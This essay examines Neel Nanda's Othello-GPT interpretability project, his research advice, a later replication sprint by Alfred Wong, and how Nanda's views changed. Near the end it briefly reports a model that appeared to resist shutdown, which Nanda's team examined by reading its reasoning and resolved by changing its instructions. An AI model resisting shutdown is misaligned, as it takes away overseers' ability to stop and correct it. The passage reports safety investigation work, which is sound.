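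None of this explains how the network computes the board state. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points to a mechanism that Lin and colleagues found in 2024, in which a neuron in layer 1 responds to a capturing move and updates the captured discs. One such neuron responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, regardless of whose discs they are, so it sometimes makes mistakes that later layers have to correct. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network combines many local rules like this one, but they could not rule out that it also learned a single general procedure.

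A network may also apply the rules inconsistently even when a probe reads the board accurately. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games can treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that leads to the same board. They therefore studied illegal moves in the version trained on random games. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could separate the illegal moves into those onto occupied squares, those that trap nothing and those made out of turn.

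Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the residual stream shifts from one move to the next. This detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rose to about 75% when they ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder beforehand, a network that re-expresses them as a small number of active features. These results are correlations, and they have not yet tested whether changing the activations would make the network play illegal moves.

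## The post's advice and how well it is supported

Nanda opens his advice by warning that he has no idea whether following it is a good idea, especially for people new to the field. He had enough experience to guess which checks he could skip, and he thinks he was lucky that the project was so fruitful. He also tells readers to beware of generalising from one example. Still, his account is detailed enough for readers to compare each piece of advice with what happened.

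### Acting before feeling ready

Nanda thinks the most important change by far was suppressing his perfectionism. When he noticed he was stuck looking for the best or most principled method, he made himself try something instead. He couldn't construct two games with similar boards, so he changed only the last move. Later, he had no principled way to test edits on many games, so he reversed one coordinate at one move to see what would happen. The first decision led him to L5N1393, and the second gave him the first sign that simple linear edits work.

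Nanda also advises pursuing ideas that would be "big if true". He did this when he went straight from his hunch about turns to training a probe. This was a good choice partly because the test was quick to set up and likely to show if the hunch was wrong. In that case, a linear probe trained only on black's turns should have done about as badly as Li and colleagues' linear probes, which had mislabelled about a fifth of the squares. Studying more neurons first would not have answered the main question, because a few neurons that respond to relative colour don't show that the network stores the whole board linearly. The project offers no evidence about whether to pursue big ideas that take months to test.

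Nanda also recommends quick and dirty hacks, which had mixed results in his own project. Fifty games were enough to show the pattern in L5N1393. But choosing a late layer for the probe to save time contributed to his error about blank squares. He caught that error himself, and he says that anyone who skimps on rigour should go back and check, though a full check of his own work took a second researcher and a paper.

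### Going deep and moving on

Nanda thinks newcomers often avoid projects that feel too small, such as explaining a single neuron, because they assume only work that can be automated and scaled is interesting. He asked why patching one neuron had such a large effect, and the answer suggested a principle behind the whole network. It helped that the neuron, L5N1393, was typical in the relevant way. He also found neurons in layer 7 that seemed specialised to the first move of the game, and studying one of those might have taught him little about the board. He reduced this risk by looking at several other neurons before he trusted the principle.

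He also advises researchers to notice when they have stopped learning and move on. After training the probe, he was often tempted to inspect more neurons and attention patterns, and he did better when he stopped. This advice is in tension with the advice to go deep, and the only test he offers is whether one is still learning. The test worked for L5N1393, which he left half explained once it had given him the idea about turns. It worked less well for the attention patterns, which he gave up on because he was learning nothing from them. They contained the same clue about turns, but he didn't yet know how to read it.

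In a 2025 guide for newcomers, he puts rough numbers on this. Someone exploring a small project should change approach after two hours without learning anything. On a larger project, the limit is about five hours, and after two days without progress the researcher should seriously consider doing something else.

Before he had a specific question, Nanda aimed to gain "surface area", his term for building intuition by playing with concrete examples and plotting whatever seems interesting. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he describes three modes of research: trying to confirm a hypothesis, trying to break it, and gathering information about something that confuses him. He says the third has been the most productive for him.

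The Othello project supports this, but Nanda's exploration had more direction than the advice suggests. He began with two possible explanations for the failure of linear probes, one of which was that the network stored some simpler property. This gave him a reason to care about a neuron that switched on and off with the turns. In the same interview, he says that surprises are hard to notice without some idea of what is going on. He recommends having several hypotheses and expecting all of them to be wrong.

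### What made 20 hours enough

Nanda recommends algorithmic problems because they have a right answer, are easier to reason about and make it easy to construct inputs. In Othello, he could calculate the exact board at every move, which he needed for his averages over 30 boards. He acknowledges that such tasks are also less interesting and less like what real models do. In his first post, he adds that Othello is far simpler than language, and that Othello-GPT is probably larger than its task requires, while language models are always too small for theirs. Choosing an algorithmic task therefore makes quick results more likely, but those results are less likely to apply elsewhere.

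Nanda learned enough about Othello in less than an hour of play to recognise C0, D1 and E2 as a possible capture, but his experience in interpretability had taken much longer to acquire. He already had a sense of which algorithms a transformer can easily implement, and he was using TransformerLens, a software library he had written for this kind of exploration. The 20 hours exclude this preparation, so a beginner with the same deadline would be attempting a much harder project.

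He also stresses good tools, because fast research depends on a short wait between an idea and its result. The most useful were a heat map of the logits on the board and a function that turned a list of moves into a picture of the position. But he spent about 4 of the 20 hours making and debugging plots, and thinks he could have spent much less.

### Neurons and attention heads

Nanda made much more progress with MLP neurons than with attention heads, and he attributes this to knowing how to think about a board but not about a list of past moves.

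Later work supports this explanation. Nanda and colleagues used the finished probe to interpret the heads in the first layer. For each square, they compared the vector that a head writes when someone has played there with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so the heads write nearly the opposite of "empty" for filled squares. Researchers could interpret the heads once they had directions with a known meaning. It therefore seems better to start with components whose inputs or outputs one already understands, which in Othello-GPT happened to be neurons.

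Many of the neurons also seemed to have a single meaning, which helped. In the Inside View interview, Nanda warns that neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so this advice might not have applied to them. In image models, he says, neurons seem to have clearer meanings, such as a car wheel or a cat.

### The limits of one success

Nanda reconstructed his steps afterwards, so they may connect more neatly in the post than they did at the time. Selection is a more serious problem, because people are less likely to write up a fast project that fails, and readers therefore see mostly successes.

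When a reader commented that the result made them want to try fast research too, Nanda replied that he had tried similar experiments since, "but with much less success". He blamed this on not clearing enough time and not getting into a state of flow. He may be right, but later attempts would also tend to go worse if the first project was lucky. He doesn't say how many other attempts he made, so we can't calculate a success rate. He also says that writing up the results took a month of his spare time, so the 20 hours cover only the discovery.

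The same reader made the broader objection that researchers might keep finding the parts of a network that are easy to understand without ever realising that other parts exist. Nanda agreed that this was plausible and that his work was not notable evidence against it, though he called the concern basically unfalsifiable. He argued that each success should still make people more optimistic about how far interpretability can go. The objection also applies to his advice, which he drew from a problem that turned out to be solvable in a weekend.

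### Whether thought alone could have found the answer

In hindsight, there is a simple argument for relative colour. If every disc on an Othello board changes colour, black's legal moves become white's. A neuron that detects an empty C0 with "theirs" on D1 and "mine" on E2 therefore works for both players. With absolute colours, the network would need a separate detector for each player and would also have to check whose turn it is.

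Nanda gives a further reason in his interview with The Inside View. Black and white are the natural labels for a person who updates the board after every move, but a transformer works out all the positions in parallel. Nanda and colleagues concede in a footnote that relative colour makes sense for the model, given the symmetry of the game. Nanda also says he has since seen the same observation in Haoxing Du's analysis of models that play Go.

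So someone could have found the answer by reasoning, but Li and colleagues had not, and neither had Nanda before he studied the neuron. As Nanda reports it, Olah predicted only that the model had some linear representation. A researcher could also have listed several ways to label the discs and trained a linear probe on each. That would have taken little effort, but it works only if the list includes the right labels. In *My Research Process*, a 2025 post, Nanda says that a researcher who is still exploring should usually consider "something I haven't thought of yet" the most likely explanation. The neuron was useful because it suggested another way to label the discs.

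The 2023 paper shows little of this search. Nanda and colleagues introduce relative colour as their "key insight" and go straight to training probes. The main text leaves out Nanda's patching experiments and L5N1393. It does show attention heads that alternate between the two players' moves, but as further evidence for relative colour, not as a clue that Nanda had missed. The paper also draws the lesson that labels that seem sensible to a person may not suit the model, but readers need the blog post to see how Nanda found better ones. Nanda considers the paper more rigorous but "much terser and less fun", and he recommends reading both.

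### A second sprint on Othello

In early 2025, Alfred Wong gave himself 16 hours over two days for a similar project. It was his first attempt at interpretability research, so it offers a rough comparison with the work of Nanda, who had more experience. Wong had already trained a smaller model on a 6-by-6 board and replicated the linear probes, but he felt slowed by messy code and unproductive experiments. He used an application to Nanda's mentoring programme as a deadline.

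Wong wanted to know how the model computes the board, and for the sprint he narrowed this to how it determines which squares are empty. He found an attention head in layer 2 that seemed to deal almost entirely with the square D5. The head attended to the move at D5 if there had been one, and otherwise to the first move of the game. The probe's direction for an empty D5 accounted for more than half of the variation in the head's output. But when he tried to confirm the mechanism from the head's weights, the plots were hard to interpret, and he called his original conclusion "fairly lacklustre".

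The result improved when Nanda replaced his shortcuts. During the sprint, he had estimated the latest move by subtracting one probe from another, so he trained a probe for it directly. He had also assumed that the model's vectors for each position in the game still had the same meaning by layer 2. They did not, so he trained a probe for position as well. With these changes, he could show how the head's weights implement the rule. The head writes that D5 is not empty if someone has played there, and that it is empty otherwise.

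Nanda still couldn't explain why the head exists, because by the end of the first layer the model has already computed which squares are empty. He suggested removing the head to see what changes, but left that for later. He also read the literature only after the sprint, and says reading it first makes more sense.

Wong's experience supports the advice to narrow the question, since doing so took him from a stalled project to a specific mechanism. It also shows how much a fast result can depend on what comes afterwards. Wong found nothing as general as relative colour, which fits Nanda's view that he was lucky with his own project.

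### What Nanda advises now

Nanda has since written much more about method. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. He says he has supervised more than 20 papers, so this advice has a broader basis than one weekend's work. He warns, though, that it reflects his own experience and may not suit everyone. He still cites the Othello post as an example of exploration.

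Nanda still emphasizes speed and now recommends short projects to beginners. His guide for newcomers suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of one to two weeks. It advises switching to something else after each sprint unless the project is going very well. The early projects are for practice, so it matters little if one fails.

The larger change is in how much he says about doubt. In *My Research Process*, he estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. He tells researchers not to stop exploring as soon as they have a plausible hypothesis, yet he did something close to that when he skipped the other neurons and trained a probe. But his decision fits well with his advice to do quick experiments first and not to be too sceptical to explore a promising idea. He also says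 that exciting results are more likely than others to be false, so a researcher who pursues an idea because it would be "big if true" should try especially hard to disprove it. He notes that people need different advice, since some get stuck in rabbit holes while others never start.

He has changed his mind about which problems to choose. The guide lists toy models trained on algorithmic tasks among the field's past fads, including his own earlier work on them. He thinks researchers already know that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real models. He is also less keen on tracing one behaviour to a few heads and layers, because researchers who had found such a circuit often had no obvious next step. He now wants a new circuit to reveal something deeper about the model. He still considers activation patching, linear probes and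 maximum activating examples essential for beginners to learn.

His goals have changed too. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he says he no longer expects to reverse-engineer models completely and sees interpretability as one useful safety tool among many. He still prefers to try the simplest method first. When a model appeared to resist being shut down, his team began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that it was only trying to finish its task. The resistance disappeared when they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, so they didn't need to analyze its internals.

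The guide also recommends using AI heavily for coding, searching the literature and criticising one's own arguments. Nanda is more cautious about coding agents, which he considers useful for throwaway work and first drafts but bad for learning. If an AI wrote most of the code, he advises researchers to rewrite key experiments by hand before publishing. He expected his advice on learning with AI to go out of date quickly. In a comment on *How I Think About My Research Process*, one reader described putting research principles from such posts into the standing instructions for AI models, but had not yet tested how much they helped.
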